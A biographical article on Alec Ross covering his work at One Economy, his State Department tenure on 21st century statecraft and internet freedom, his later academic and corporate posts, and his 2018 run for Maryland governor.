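# Alec Ross: a career in teaching, digital inclusion, diplomacy, writing and investing

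## Teaching in Baltimore and building One Economy, 1994 to 2008

Alec Ross (born 30 November 1971) is an American technology policy adviser and author. He began his career as a schoolteacher in Baltimore, and in 2000 he helped found One Economy, a nonprofit that brought internet access and online information to low-income households. From 2009 to 2013 he was Senior Advisor for Innovation to Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State. He has since written books including *The Industries of the Future* (2016) and *The Raging 2020s* (2021), taught at universities in the United States and Italy, advised investors and run unsuccessfully for governor of Maryland.

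### Early life, teaching and the Enterprise Foundation

Ross grew up in Charleston, West Virginia, the son of a lawyer and a paralegal. At 12 he moved to Rome for a year to live with his grandfather, Ray DePaulo, the commercial minister at the US embassy. The year gave him a close view of diplomatic life some 25 years before he joined the State Department. He studied history at Northwestern University in Illinois and graduated in 1994.

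Teach For America, a US programme that places recent graduates as teachers in schools in low-income areas, usually for two years, then sent him to Baltimore. For two years he taught sixth grade, whose pupils are mostly 11 or 12, at Booker T. Washington Middle School, in a Black neighbourhood on the city's west side. According to The Washington Informer, he later counted the job among his proudest professional achievements. He says it mainly gave him an attachment to the city. In Baltimore Media Blog's *Maryland Votes 2018 Q&A*, he said that he fell in love with the maths teacher across the hall and that they had called Baltimore home ever since. He made both statements during his campaign for governor, when experience teaching in the city's schools was useful to him as a candidate.

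After teaching, Ross became special assistant to the president of the Enterprise Foundation, a housing nonprofit that the developer James Rouse had founded in 1982. Baltimore Fishbowl described the job as community development work. It connects his teaching to his later work at One Economy, which used affordable housing to reach people in their homes.

### How One Economy worked

Ross and three colleagues founded One Economy in 2000. Its chief executive was Rey Ramsey, who had earlier run Oregon's housing department, according to Next TV's *Rey Ramsey*. About five years after the founding, in remarks that HispanicAd printed, Ramsey recalled the group starting work in a basement in Washington, D.C.

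They worked on the digital divide, the gap between people who have internet access and the skills to use it and people who do not. One Economy placed unusual emphasis on skills. In *Testimony of Rey Ramsey* (2008), given to a committee of the House of Representatives, Ramsey said that consumers in more than 90 percent of the country could choose among at least three broadband providers. Yet according to the Census figures he cited, 76 percent of households earning more than $50,000 a year had broadband, compared with only 35 percent of those earning less. Ramsey argued that availability and price explained less of this difference than people assumed. Many families worried about safety online or did not see what the internet was for, and in a 2007 survey by the Pew Internet and American Life project, a third of non-users said they were just not interested.

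One of Ramsey's own examples did not fit that argument well. The Warm Springs reservation in Oregon already had a wireless network, but he conceded that residents were slow to sign up partly because it cost about $50 a month. He still thought that cheap access alone would leave many people offline.

One Economy ran three programmes at once. The first put broadband into affordable housing, where one agreement with a landlord could reach many low-income homes. One Economy also campaigned for changes in housing policy. *One Economy Provides Tools to Improve People's Lives* (2008), a case study by Cisco, one of the organisation's funders, credits that campaign with changes to affordable housing policies in 42 states.

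The Beehive, a free multilingual website, covered money, schooling, jobs, health and family. Visitors could get homework help, look for child care or find out how to claim unemployment benefits. Its tax service is the clearest example of what the founders intended. The Earned Income Tax Credit is a federal payment to low-paid workers, and Ramsey testified that 70 percent of the families who received it paid somebody to prepare their return, while as many as a quarter of those who qualified never got it. With the tax preparer H&R Block and the online broker E*TRADE, One Economy offered free filing through the Beehive. Families who used it in 2008 received nearly $10 million in refunds, averaging $1,000, which implies about 10,000 returns. Because the government already owed them that money, the site's contribution was the fees they saved and any credits they would otherwise have failed to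 claim.

The Digital Connectors programme trained young people in technology, leadership, marketing and digital media. They then helped others in their communities get online. Cisco counted more than 1,200 participants between 2001 and 2008, who gave over 42,000 hours of service, about 35 hours each.

All of these came together in Greene County, North Carolina, a poor rural county that Ramsey presented to Congress as a model. From 2003 the schools gave every pupil from sixth to twelfth grade a laptop, the county hired a company to build a wireless network, and One Economy helped to make a local version of the Beehive. Young people from the county taught residents to use it. Ramsey reported that average scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, rose from 930 to 971 in two years, and that 84 percent of the 2007 graduating class applied to college, against less than 26 percent before the laptops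 arrived. He offered no similar county for comparison, and so much changed at once that nobody could tell how much One Economy had contributed to these large gains. He claimed only part of the credit. Broadband had also become available to 89 percent of the county, and nearly a quarter of households had bought a connection, which supported his point about access.

### Funders, results and Ross's part

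Comcast, Google, Cisco and AT&T were among the large technology and telecoms companies that backed the work, according to Next TV's *New Initiative Will Promote Digital Advancement*. Cisco and its foundation made about 20 grants of cash and equipment. In 2001 and 2002 Cisco also lent 13 staff, who wrote guidelines for installing technology in housing developments and helped build the information portal. The companies' support was partly self-interested, since Comcast and AT&T sell broadband and Cisco sells the equipment that carries it.

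By 2008, Ross's last year there, One Economy had brought broadband into the homes of more than 300,000 people, by Cisco's count. It had also opened an international branch, One Global Economy, which set up Beehive sites in Turkey and in South Durban, South Africa. Ramsey told Congress that the organisation's work had reached 15 million people since its founding. That figure is hard to accept as a count of individuals, because the Beehive had received about 13.5 million visits by March 2008, including repeat visits. Spanish-language users made 2.4 million of those visits. The figures come from One Economy or a company that funded it, and most measure use, so they are decent evidence that a small nonprofit had grown quickly but weak evidence of how much its users' lives improved.

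The grandest description of One Economy comes from Ross's own biographies. Belfer Center's *Future of Diplomacy Project and Diplomacy PIC luncheon with Alec Ross* and Disruptor Awards' *Alec Ross* both say that it grew during his eight years there from four people in a basement to the "world's largest digital divide organization". Neither gives a measure of size to support the phrase.

Ross's own contribution to this work is hard to determine. He was one of four founders and stayed for eight years, but Ramsey was chief executive and spoke for the organisation publicly. Neither Ramsey's testimony nor Cisco's case study mentions Ross. It is fair to credit him with helping to build the organisation, but not with any particular result.

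### The federal grant after Ross left

Ross was in government by the spring of 2009. That November, Ramsey announced that he would also leave One Economy, to run the technology industry group TechNet from January (Casey, 2009, *Broadband People Column*). One Economy's best-documented project therefore ran without either of them.

The money came from the federal stimulus that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, awarded One Economy $28,519,482. NTIA's *21st Century Information and Support Ecosystem* describes the project, which used One Economy's old model on a larger scale. One Economy planned to work in 159 housing developments and low-income communities across 31 states and the District of Columbia, build networks in public housing, train 2,500 Digital Connectors, produce online content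 and advertise the benefits of broadband.

One Economy's *Annual Performance Progress Report for Sustainable Broadband Adoption* (2013) explains how the connections worked. In some buildings, up to eight homes shared one business-grade line through a wireless router, so each connection cost less than the market rate. Elsewhere, internet companies donated service or sold it cheaply in bulk. Residents paid nothing for 12 to 24 months, after which the landlord could buy the service for less than $10 a month per household. One Economy also hired residents to look after the network and teach their neighbours. It expected that people who had learned to use the internet would want a better connection and pay for it.

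The project started slowly. By the end of 2010 One Economy had filled 18 of the 159 jobs it planned for local residents. In July 2011 an anonymous reviewer on GreatNonprofits' *One Economy Corporation* page accused it of laying off staff and diverting grant money to other purposes, but offered no evidence. Technical problems with internet providers then forced One Economy to arrange new installation dates with its landlords. The project was still delayed when One Economy filed its *Quarterly Performance Progress Report for Sustainable Broadband Adoption* (2013) on 30 April 2013, but it caught up within three months. The last column below comes from One Economy's final *Quarterly Performance Progress Report* (2014).

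| Measure | Target | By 31 March 2013 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households connected | 27,000 | 22,313 | 27,001 |
| Training participants | 235,000 | 243,472 | 266,714 |
| New household subscribers | 150,000 | 22,313 | 180,000 |

The number of connected households is the most reliable of these results, since One Economy could count the homes it had wired. The training figure is sound, but the training was brief. One Economy listed 266,714 people in basic internet and computer courses and the same number of training hours, an average of one hour each. The Digital Connectors received far more training, with a course of over 156 hours, plus 56 hours of community service, according to NTIA.

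One Economy expected most of the 180,000 new subscribers to be people who signed up at their own expense, encouraged by its training and advertising, so it needed an outside evaluator to estimate how many there were. The Joint Center, a partner organisation, was managing a two-year study. Late installations left gaps in the programme's timeline, which disrupted the data collection and the study's original design, and the Joint Center also changed leadership. In April 2013, with five months of the grant left, One Economy told NTIA that a redesigned second-year study would be able to measure "correlative relationships" between its programmes and broadband adoption.

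The evaluator, Prime Group, surveyed random samples of people by telephone. One Economy's July 2013 *Quarterly Performance Progress Report* lists the survey locations as Chicago, Los Angeles, Raleigh, San Diego and Washington, where One Economy had been active, and Baltimore and Columbus, Ohio, which served as controls. Prime Group then applied its findings to four more cities. This kind of comparison can show that subscriptions grew faster where One Economy worked, but it cannot establish that One Economy was the reason. With only two control cities and no reliable data from the first year, the evaluator had little means of separating the programme's effect from cheaper local broadband, a recovering job market or other differences between the cities.

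One Economy nevertheless entered the full 180,000 on a federal form that asked for subscribers who "can be attributed to" the project. Its preliminary figure in July had been 67,503. It also gave NTIA two smaller estimates of how many people had benefited, counting only those in the buildings it connected. The Joint Center estimated 55,892 from census data on the surrounding blocks. One Economy suggested about 81,000 because use on its networks was roughly three times the number of connected homes, though this may count people with several devices more than once. The grant clearly paid for 27,001 connections, but it is unknown how many other households went online because of it.

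### When One Economy closed

One Economy's closing date is usually given as 2012. That date comes from the founders, who listed the organisation's dates as "2000 – 2012" in an October 2020 press release launching a successor, Centri Tech (PR Newswire, *Founding Members Of Global Non-Profit One Economy Corporation Announce Formation Of Centri*, 2020). By then Ramsey preferred the term "digital advancement" to "digital divide", which he told Next TV carried the wrong connotation.

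The date cannot be right, because One Economy was still wiring homes in the spring of 2013. Its evaluator finished work on 17 September that year, shortly before the grant ended. That same month, a reviewer on GreatNonprofits wrote that One Economy was running a free tax-filing site and a school for low-income students in North Carolina. A staff member filed the final federal report on 7 February 2014.

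Tax records help only a little in dating One Economy's closure. The listing *One Economy Corporation* on 501c3lookup, a website that copies Internal Revenue Service (IRS) data, gives December 2011 as the last tax period on file, with revenue of $23.8 million, and 15 May 2015 as the date the charity lost its tax exemption. Under the IRS's *Automatic Revocation of Exemption*, a charity that files no return for three years in a row loses its exemption on the due date of the third return. One Economy therefore seems to have filed nothing for 2012, 2013 or 2014. It was still operating in at least 2012 and 2013, so the missing returns do not establish when it closed.

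One Economy most likely wound down after its federal grant ended in September 2013. Losing that income would be an obvious reason for a charity of its size to close, but this is an inference from the timing. The exact date and cause are unclear.

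## The 2008 Obama campaign and four years at the State Department

### The campaign and the transition

In 2008 Ross moved from One Economy to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. According to the Belfer Center, he was Convener of the Technology, Media & Telecommunications Policy Committee. The Washington Post's *Diplomatic efforts get tech support* (2009) adds that he worked under Julius Genachowski, the campaign's top technology adviser. His job seems to have been mainly organisational. According to the full article, which the blog Life After Jerusalem reprinted, he managed hundreds of policy advisers drawing up Obama's technology and innovation plan, and gave assignments to much better-known people, such as Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and the Stanford law professor Larry Lessig.

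Ross had no formal training in technology and, unlike most of Washington's specialists in the field, had not come up through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. So many people contributed to the plan that it is hard to trace any particular proposal to him. He later described the campaign's internet policies as domestic in focus, and said at the end of 2009 that the FCC and the Commerce Department were putting them into effect.

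After the election he joined the presidential transition team. He told an audience at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that he had looked for the part of government with the least innovation and use of technology, and had settled on foreign policy. The Brookings transcript, *U.S. Diplomacy in the Age of Facebook and Twitter* (2009), also records his plans for the job and the doubts of people in the room. In *Alec Ross Goes To State*, an admirer at Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on internet policy, predicted that his appointment would help the State Department coordinate with the agencies handling broadband at home.

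### A post in Clinton's office

Ross started on 6 April 2009 as Senior Advisor for Innovation, a post Hillary Clinton created for him. He reported to her chief of staff, Cheryl Mills, and sat across the hall from Clinton, according to the Aspen Institute. He told the Brookings audience that Clinton had put the job in her own office so as not to bury it. He ran no bureau, and his title left out the word "technology" because he wanted the department to use technology within its existing strategies for non-proliferation, narcotics, governance and development instead of writing a separate technology strategy.

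This gave him access to Clinton but little direct control over staff or money. Fergus Hanson, an Australian researcher, spent four months in Washington studying what he called ediplomacy, the use of the internet and related tools for diplomacy. In *Revolution @State*, Hanson (2012) counted 25 headquarters units doing such work, with more than 150 full-time staff. The best known, the Office of eDiplomacy, dated from 2002 and had grown to about 80 people under Richard Boly, though only half of them worked solely on ediplomacy. It also managed a fund of $2 million a year that Clinton had set aside for employees' own ideas. One award of $17,500 paid for an app that gave Americans in Guangzhou readings from the US mission's air-quality monitor. Hanson observed that Ross and Clinton received most of the publicity, but Ross ran neither the office nor the fund.

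In *Baked in and wired*, a sequel finished later in 2012, Hanson explained how an experiment became a programme. After the first dozen or so projects, Clinton ordered a review of what had worked. The reviewers asked which successes had depended on the people running them, and only those that would have worked under anybody became models for the rest of the department. Clinton's team then looked for officials in bureaus and embassies who would champion the methods, while Ross promoted them to foreign governments. According to the Baltimore Style article *The New Statesman*, he was spending nearly three-quarters of his time abroad.

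Ross said that ideas moved much more slowly through government than at One Economy, where he could try them with little delay. In Luecke's *An Interview with Alec Ross, State Department Senior Advisor for Innovation*, Ross said that by late 2011 he was "obsessed with institutionalization". He taught every new ambassador at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's training school. He told them that they did not have to use Twitter themselves, but that they had to understand how people in their host country got information and protect the embassy staff who worked online.

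### Ross and his colleagues

Ross and Jared Cohen had separate jobs, though press coverage often treated them as a pair. Condoleezza Rice, Clinton's predecessor, had hired Cohen when he was 24 for the Policy Planning staff, the department's internal think tank, and he was already working on digital projects when Ross arrived. Cohen was responsible for the most famous intervention of the period. During the protests that followed Iran's election in June 2009, he asked Twitter to postpone scheduled maintenance so that Iranians could keep using it, and the company agreed. Cohen left the department around the start of September 2010 to run a new division at Google, according to *Former State Department official to head 'Google Ideas'* (2010).

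It is less clear who thought of 21st century statecraft, the department's name for using the internet, mobile phones and social media in diplomacy and development. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who headed Policy Planning until 2011, said that it "came out of Alec Ross" (Shorenstein Center, 2011). Hanson credited Ross, Cohen and Slaughter with much of the thinking, but he believed that Rice and Colin Powell had laid foundations before them and that Ben Scott, who joined Ross's team in 2010, deserved more recognition than he got. Hanson's account is probably the better guide, because he interviewed officials across the department, while Slaughter was praising a colleague.

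### Four projects

The text-message appeal after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 produced the clearest result. The department set up a free short code, a brief number that people could text to give $10. Baltimore Style reported that the appeal raised more than $40 million in two weeks. Hanson put the total in the tens of millions and credited the department without singling out Ross. Ross called it a giving programme "the likes of which this world had never seen" and cited it as evidence that government could innovate. The total does not show how well charities spent the money.

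Mobile banking was more ambitious. Kenyan phone companies had built a way to send money over the mobile network, and by 2009 about 7 million of Kenya's 38 million people were using it. Ross wanted to spread it to places with few bank branches and a lot of corruption. He said the department had helped bring it to Afghanistan to pay the police and security forces, since money sent to an officer's phone passes through fewer hands than cash. In eastern Congo, where economic output was $184 per person, he had found three wireless networks when his plane landed, and about 40 percent of people already had phones. This suggested an opportunity for mobile banking there but didn't show that a payment system was already working. At that point, the department's role in Africa was to introduce payment experts to phone companies and regulators.

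Kristin Lord, a public diplomacy specialist who questioned Ross at Brookings, pointed out that only 28 percent of Afghans could read, which limited what text messages could do. She asked whether officials might choose new tools when radio or a public meeting would work better. Ross answered that the department had the opposite problem, because it still communicated as if it were in the age of broadcasting. That was a fair description, but it didn't address the literacy problem. Afghanistan's networks were also vulnerable. According to the Benton Institute's *Diplomacy Makes A Call To Tech Support*, Ross said that the Taliban forced them to shut down at night and then carried out raids unseen.

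Ross described a system for reporting drug crime in Mexico without going to the police in person. A witness would text a free number, and a trusted nonprofit would remove any identifying details and put the report on a public map. The police would then have a fixed time in which to visit the place and report what they found. The nonprofit would publish their findings too, so the public could check on the police. The moderator, Ted Piccone, worried that people would send false tips about their enemies. Ross replied that anyone could do the same with an emergency call, and that the central office would still be able to trace abuse. This was a weakness in the design, because an office that could trace malicious senders could also trace honest ones, and criminal gangs had a reason to get at its records. In December 2009 the system was still a plan with no results to report, and officials were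 negotiating how quickly the police would have to respond.

The fourth project, a visit to Syria in 2010, brought the most ridicule. Cohen and Ross led a delegation that met President Bashar al-Assad, with whose government the United States hoped to improve relations. During the trip Cohen tweeted about the best frappuccino in Syria, and the US press reacted badly. Clinton's staff told Hanson that she was not troubled. The American Interest (2012) made the more serious criticism that neither official seemed to give much weight to Assad's suppression of dissent at the time. Less than a year later Assad began killing protesters on a large scale. The visit did not cause the killings, but there is no sign that it moderated his rule.

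Ross also led Civil Society 2.0, which taught grassroots organisations abroad to use websites and text-message campaigns, partly at events called TechCamps. Hanson attended one in Bucharest. The value of the training depends on what participants did afterwards, which is much harder to measure than donations to Haiti.

### The argument for 21st century statecraft

In *21st Century Statecraft*, a post on the State Department's blog, Ross defined the policy as "complementing traditional foreign policy tools" with others suited to a connected world. He argued that mobile phones and the internet took power from governments and other large institutions and gave it to individuals and small groups. He compared them to the printing press, which had ended the Catholic Church's control of the written word and so helped break its authority in Europe.

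He then argued that the change would happen whether or not the United States took part. During his first eight months in government, the estimated number of mobile phones in the world rose from 4.1 billion to 4.6 billion, and 70 percent of them were in developing countries. Hezbollah was recruiting in internet cafés in Beirut and al-Qaeda was using online video, so in his view, staying away would leave the technology to such groups. Ross also saw an economic benefit, and cited a World Bank finding that each 10 percent increase in a country's use of mobile technology was associated with a 0.8 percent increase in its GDP. He called this a correlation, and it doesn't show that phones caused the growth, because people also buy more phones as they grow richer.

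From 2010 this argument was closely tied to internet freedom, the US policy of opposing online censorship and supporting open access to the internet abroad. Clinton set out the policy in a speech that January. Ross made the argument in its most sweeping form in October 2011, when he said that the struggles of the 21st century would be between open and closed societies, as those of the 20th had been between left and right.

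Brookings' *Internet Freedom*, the chapter of Hanson's second study that deals with this policy, estimates that the department would spend close to $100 million on it between 2008 and 2012. Most of the money went through the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor, so Ross was an advocate for the programme and not its manager. Grants paid for several kinds of tool:

- a portable wireless network that activists could use when a government shut down the internet
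- a phone app that erased an arrested activist's contacts and messages and sent out a warning
- online advertisements, in 12 authoritarian countries, that showed people who had reached a blocked site how to get around the block.

Western companies were meanwhile selling governments equipment for watching their citizens. In December 2011 The Washington Post reported on a surveillance trade show in Maryland where officials from 43 countries could shop for it. The sellers included 15 US companies. The organiser, Jerry Lucas, compared the business to selling guns, which some buyers would use in self-defence and others to commit crimes. Ross criticised Lucas on Twitter.

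The following April, Obama signed an order against anyone who supplied Iran or Syria with technology for surveillance that led to human rights abuses. The order went well beyond a rebuke on Twitter, but it covered only those two countries, both hostile to the United States. Lucas's most popular show was in Dubai, and he said Middle Eastern governments were the most eager buyers.

### Morozov and other critics

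The policy's most persistent critic was Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus. In *The Net Delusion*, Morozov (2011) attacked what he called cyber-utopianism, the refusal to admit that online communication has a harmful side. He did not reject the internet as a means of promoting democracy, but he wanted governments to begin with the politics of each country.

The charge of utopianism is weak as a criticism of Ross personally. He had said in 2009 that nobody could "sprinkle the Internet on a foreign policy challenge" and get a good result. He gave the example of Iran, where protesters had organised online and spread a phone video of a young woman's death around the world, while the authorities used the same networks to find and punish them. In February 2011, soon after the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt, he said on The Kojo Nnamdi Show that technology had helped protesters organise but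 had not caused the uprisings. By the end of that year he was gloomier, telling Luecke that the internet strengthened the political extremes and was poor at building consensus, and that he was "hopeful but not optimistic" about the new Arab governments.

*The real challenge for Internet freedom* (2011) makes Morozov's other main objection, which is harder to answer: Washington was encouraging young activists while supporting the friendly dictators they opposed. Morozov wrote that it should stop backing the dictators and that its enthusiasm for the internet gave it an excuse not to. In a passage that Loewenstein quotes, he added that the State Department's closeness to US internet companies had persuaded hostile governments that internet freedom was a "Trojan horse" for American power. That suspicion could endanger the people the policy was supposed to help. Index on Censorship likewise warned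 that visible support from the department often harmed dissidents.

Ross had heard a similar complaint at Brookings more than a year before the Arab uprisings. A questioner from Freedom House, a US group that promotes democracy, said activists in Syria, Tunisia and Morocco feared the department was using technology to work on human rights without upsetting their governments. Ross replied that the United States needed balance and humility, since many of its allies had poor human rights records and its own had recently been far from its best. His answer was candid but largely conceded the point. The Nation's *Can Egypt's Internet Movement Be Exported?* similarly observed that Clinton's second speech on the subject, in February 2011, criticised Syria and Iran but left out censorship in Saudi Arabia.

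Hanson found the same inconsistency. The United States was much quieter about restrictions in allied countries such as Australia than about those in authoritarian states. It had also condemned cyber attacks while carrying them out against Iran's nuclear facilities. He was less convinced by Morozov's warning that US-funded software might give activists a false sense of security. He argued that activists would organise online whatever Washington did, because phones and the internet were too useful to give up, so it made sense to fund safer tools and train people carefully. His argument is a good one for the grants, but it does not resolve the objection about allies.

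RAND research sponsored by the State Department's human rights bureau found that freer internet access does not automatically lead to political change. Much depends on whether a country's elite is divided, whether its government has foreign support, and the social and economic position of the people who protest online. These findings favour Morozov's view that politics comes first, but are also compatible with the cautious claims Ross made in 2011.

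### What took hold by 2013

Hanson's two studies are the best independent evidence of how far the department changed. They are sympathetic, and he did part of the research from inside the Office of eDiplomacy, but he also recorded where the new methods had failed to spread. The methods were well established in public diplomacy (communication with foreign publics) and fairly well established in internet freedom and knowledge sharing among staff. They still lacked strong advocates in policy planning, consular work and contact with diaspora communities.

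The department's audience for public diplomacy on Facebook and Twitter grew from just over 8 million in January 2012 to nearly 15 million by early August, though Hanson cautioned that probably only a very small share of these people saw any given message. Public diplomacy took hold more firmly than the department's other technology work, although Ross had said in 2009 that it was "a very small part" of what technology could do for the department and that he gave it little of his own time, preferring projects such as mobile banking. Even so, in August 2012 he had 376,365 followers on Twitter, more than the State Department's main account.

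The results of the internet freedom grants are much harder to judge. The department kept many projects secret to protect the people involved, and Hanson concluded that this made their impact almost impossible to assess. In *The Failure of Internet Freedom*, Goldsmith (2018) described the collapse of the wider US internet freedom agenda, which ran from Bill Clinton's second term until Obama left office. Ross was one of its most visible advocates, but for only four of those years.

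Clinton stepped down at the start of February 2013. Ross announced his own departure on Facebook and Twitter on 3 March, according to Nextgov's *State's innovation advisor stepping down* (2013), and left on 12 March. The department gave him its Distinguished Honor Award, according to a biography published that May by USC Center on Public Diplomacy (2013). In his resignation letter, quoted in Nextgov's *State Department's innovation advisor leaves agency* (2013), he said he would become an adviser to "investors, corporations, institutions and government leaders".

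## Universities, venture capital and a run for governor after 2013

### Fellowships at Columbia, Johns Hopkins and King's College London

After he left the State Department, Ross held posts at four universities while he wrote, advised companies and ran for office. His biographies disagree about the titles, and some give old posts as current. These are the most likely titles and dates:

| University | Title | Dates |
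|---|---|---|
| Columbia University, School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) | Senior Fellow | 2013 or 2014 to 2015 |
| Johns Hopkins University | Distinguished Visiting Fellow, later given as Distinguished Senior Fellow | 2015 to 2017 |
| King's College London, Policy Institute | Visiting Professor | 2019 to 2020 |
| University of Bologna, Bologna Business School | Distinguished Adjunct Professor | Since September 2020 |

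The start date of Ross's Columbia fellowship is uncertain. He gave it as 2013 in his voter guide answers, included in The Baltimore Sun's *2018 Maryland election results*, but an online career profile, apparently based on his own account, gives 2014. His name does not appear in Columbia SIPA's September 2013 announcement, *New Faculty 2013-14* (2013). He was certainly there by February 2014, when Columbia SIPA's *Changing the Ends and Means of U.S. Foreign Policy* (2014) described him as a senior fellow "this semester" at the invitation of the dean, Merit Janow.

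His known duties that term were three public events, one on technology in diplomacy, one on innovation and economic growth, and one on the geopolitics of cyber. At the first, he argued that the United States was losing control over information more than it was losing power. He said American diplomats had made a mistake in Egypt by treating ministers and generals as their main contacts when people outside that elite were driving events. He also predicted that at least $100 billion of cryptocurrency would be in circulation within two years, but the market did not reach that size until 2017.

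Ross's title at Johns Hopkins changed in later accounts. Carnegie Council's *The Industries of the Future* (2016) described him as a "distinguished visiting fellow" when he spoke about his first book in March 2016, and infoedge, a company he advised, used the same title. By 2018 he was calling himself a former Distinguished Senior Fellow. The university may have changed his title while he was there, but "distinguished visiting fellow" is the safer one for 2016.

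The post at King's College London lasted from 2019 to 2020, according to the career profile. An undated biography on the Detroit Regional Chamber's website still lists it as current.

None of Ross's university posts was a research professorship. His degree is a bachelor's in history, and the posts are evidence that schools valued his experience in government rather than evidence of academic research. In 2013, Columbia appointed Paul Lagunes, who had a doctorate in political science and studied corruption, as a tenure-track assistant professor, a job that combines teaching with research and can become permanent. It also appointed Harry Silver, a managing director at Goldman Sachs, as a part-time senior fellow in management. Ross's fellowship was closer to Silver's. Universities generally choose such fellows, and many adjunct teachers, for their practical experience, and appoint them for a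 limited time or to teach particular courses.

### Teaching in Bologna

Ross had already spent a year in Bologna studying medieval history. In 2024 he told Il Resto del Carlino, the city's newspaper, that he had shared a tiny flat with three other students and walked 45 minutes to lectures.

Ross has held his post at Bologna Business School longer than any of the others. Kudelski Group's *Get to Know Our Governing Bodies*, a page from a Swiss company where he is a director, dates the post from September 2020 and gives his title as Distinguished Visiting Professor. A 2026 biography from Festivaletteratura, an Italian literary festival, uses the same title. The school calls him a "Distinguished Adjunct Professor" on its faculty page and in *Book Launch*, an announcement from May 2026. The difference matters a little because the school seems to use "visiting" for academics with jobs at other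 universities. Its adjuncts include consultants and company directors, and Ross fits that group much better.

He teaches business students how politics affects companies. In the Executive MBA, a degree for working managers, he gives a lesson on the technological, economic and political forces that shape international business. He also teaches a longer course on the same theme, with guest analysts, to students in five specialised programmes, including food and wine, luxury goods, and AI and manufacturing. In the English edition of the Executive MBA, students discuss academic articles on the United States, China and Europe and consider how changes in their relations affect corporate strategy.

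In 2025 he opened a new course, Geoeconomics & Geopolitics, in the Global MBA. Bologna Business School's *Geopolitics and business* (2025) describes case studies on supply chains under sanctions, competition between the major powers over technology, and energy security. Ross told the school that anyone who thought globalisation was over was "mathematically illiterate", since trade was still very high. But he thought governments were now interfering with it more than at any time since the 1980s, so companies had to decide where to put their research and factories, and whether to spread them over several regions.

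### Company boards and advisory work

Ross's longest-running company post is at the Kudelski Group, which makes anti-piracy technology for pay television and sells cybersecurity services. Kudelski Group (2014) announced his nomination as a director in March 2014, a year after he left government. The company emphasised his diplomatic work on cybersecurity and internet freedom, and described his nomination as a step towards a more international board. Shareholders elected him that April.

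Ross is a non-executive director of Kudelski SA, so he helps oversee the managers but has no management job. In April 2026 the shareholders re-elected him for one year and gave him a seat on the committee for pay and nominations, according to *Kudelski SA Shareholders Approve All Board Proposals, Elect New Director* (2026). The vote is weak evidence of what outside investors think of him, because Kudelski Group's *2025 Corporate Governance* (2026) shows that a pool of Kudelski family shareholders controlled almost 59 percent of the votes. One of them, André Kudelski, is both chairman and chief executive.

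Other companies mainly wanted his advice on technology and politics. Eurasia Group (2015), a political risk consultancy, made him a senior adviser in July 2015 to help its clients understand cyber risks and disruptive network technologies. He joined infoedge's board of advisers at about the same time.

By May 2025 Kudelski's list of his outside posts included four more companies:

- Telerivet, a US company whose software lets organisations send and receive text messages
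- Jobbatical, an Estonian company that began as a marketplace for short-term jobs abroad
- Pelliconi, an Italian maker of bottle caps
- Il Sole 24 Ore, the publisher of Italy's main business newspaper.

He joined the last of these boards in April 2022, according to the market-data site Zonebourse, which also lists him as a director of Legalpad, a Seattle company that handled work visas for start-ups. Kudelski's list doesn't include Legalpad, so he had probably left by 2025. Telerivet is closest to his government work, much of which involved text messages. He also sat on the boards of the Baltimore Community Foundation and Bologna Business School's foundation, and advised the Truman Center for National Policy.

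### Amplo and Collective Global

Ross joined the venture capital firm Amplo as a board partner in October 2018, according to Zonebourse. The press reported the appointment in May 2019, in coverage of Amplo's recruitment of political figures such as Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Sheel Tyle had founded the firm in 2017 to invest in young companies. Its investments included the share-trading app Robinhood and Andela, which trained software engineers in Africa.

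A board partner usually provides advice and introductions for a venture capital firm, and often sits on the boards of companies it backs, without being one of its full-time investors. Amplo's other board partners, as listed in F4 Fund's investor directory, include two former prime ministers, Julia Gillard of Australia and John Key of New Zealand, and the Liberian peace activist Leymah Gbowee. Amplo evidently wanted people who, like Ross, knew governments and had contacts in many countries. Ross had no background as a professional investor, and his title alone does not establish that he chose any of Amplo's investments or put his own money into them.

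Festivaletteratura's 2026 biography names Collective Global instead of Amplo. Collective Global launched in 2023 as a new and larger firm, with more than $1 billion under management, and took in Amplo as its early-stage investment business. Tyle became co-chief executive with Daniel Adamson. The new firm also buys stakes in other venture capital firms, which can entitle it to part of their fees and profits, and has a third fund for opportunities outside those two areas. The firm's managers own it jointly with large investors, including the pension fund for public employees in Orange County, California.

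According to his career profile, Ross became a board partner at Collective Global in 2024 and kept his post at Amplo, so biographies that name either firm can be correct.

### The 2018 campaign for governor

Ross entered the race for governor of Maryland in April 2017, seeking the Democratic nomination to challenge the Republican governor, Larry Hogan. He had never run for office. His central claim was that talent was everywhere but some places lacked opportunity, much the same idea that had guided One Economy.

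Education came first in his platform. He told The Baltimore Sun that he backed the findings of the Kirwan Commission, a state commission on school reform. He wanted more support for schools in poor districts, better pay for teachers, fast internet access in every school, and more community schools, which offer families services beyond ordinary lessons. To pay for the reforms, he would look first to the state's existing $43.4 billion budget, which he said might have to be redistributed, and make sure that casino revenue set aside for schools reached them.

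For adults, he proposed a $1 billion investment in "inclusive innovation", aimed especially at the more than half of Marylanders without a college degree. New institutions would work with employers to teach specific skills quickly and cheaply, and award credentials those employers recognised. He emphasised the skilled trades and people changing jobs in mid-career. He also criticised the state for concentrating on "the 'Amazons' of the world" while neglecting smaller businesses.

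Funding was the weak point. In his answers, he did not name any programme he would cut, and the only new revenue he put a figure on was $200 million to $300 million in tax from legal marijuana.

He also wanted Maryland to livestream all votes and committee hearings in its legislature, and he promised to answer any petition with at least 5,000 electronic signatures. He took the petition idea from the Obama White House, whose site had a threshold of 100,000 signatures. His government experience was a large part of his appeal to voters, and he sometimes overstated it. The Sun's guide describes him as leading technology policy for Obama's 2008 campaign, although he had worked under Julius Genachowski.

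In February 2018 Ross chose Julie Verratti, co-owner of a brewery in Silver Spring, as his candidate for lieutenant governor. She had a law degree, had worked on small-business policy in the Obama administration and had campaigned for same-sex marriage. Baltimore Fishbowl noted that beer policy was one of her specialities. Ross thought her route from community college to law school would appeal to the many Marylanders at community colleges. In MyMCMedia's *Verratti on Ticket*, Verratti said she and Ross had "progressive social values as well as business sense".

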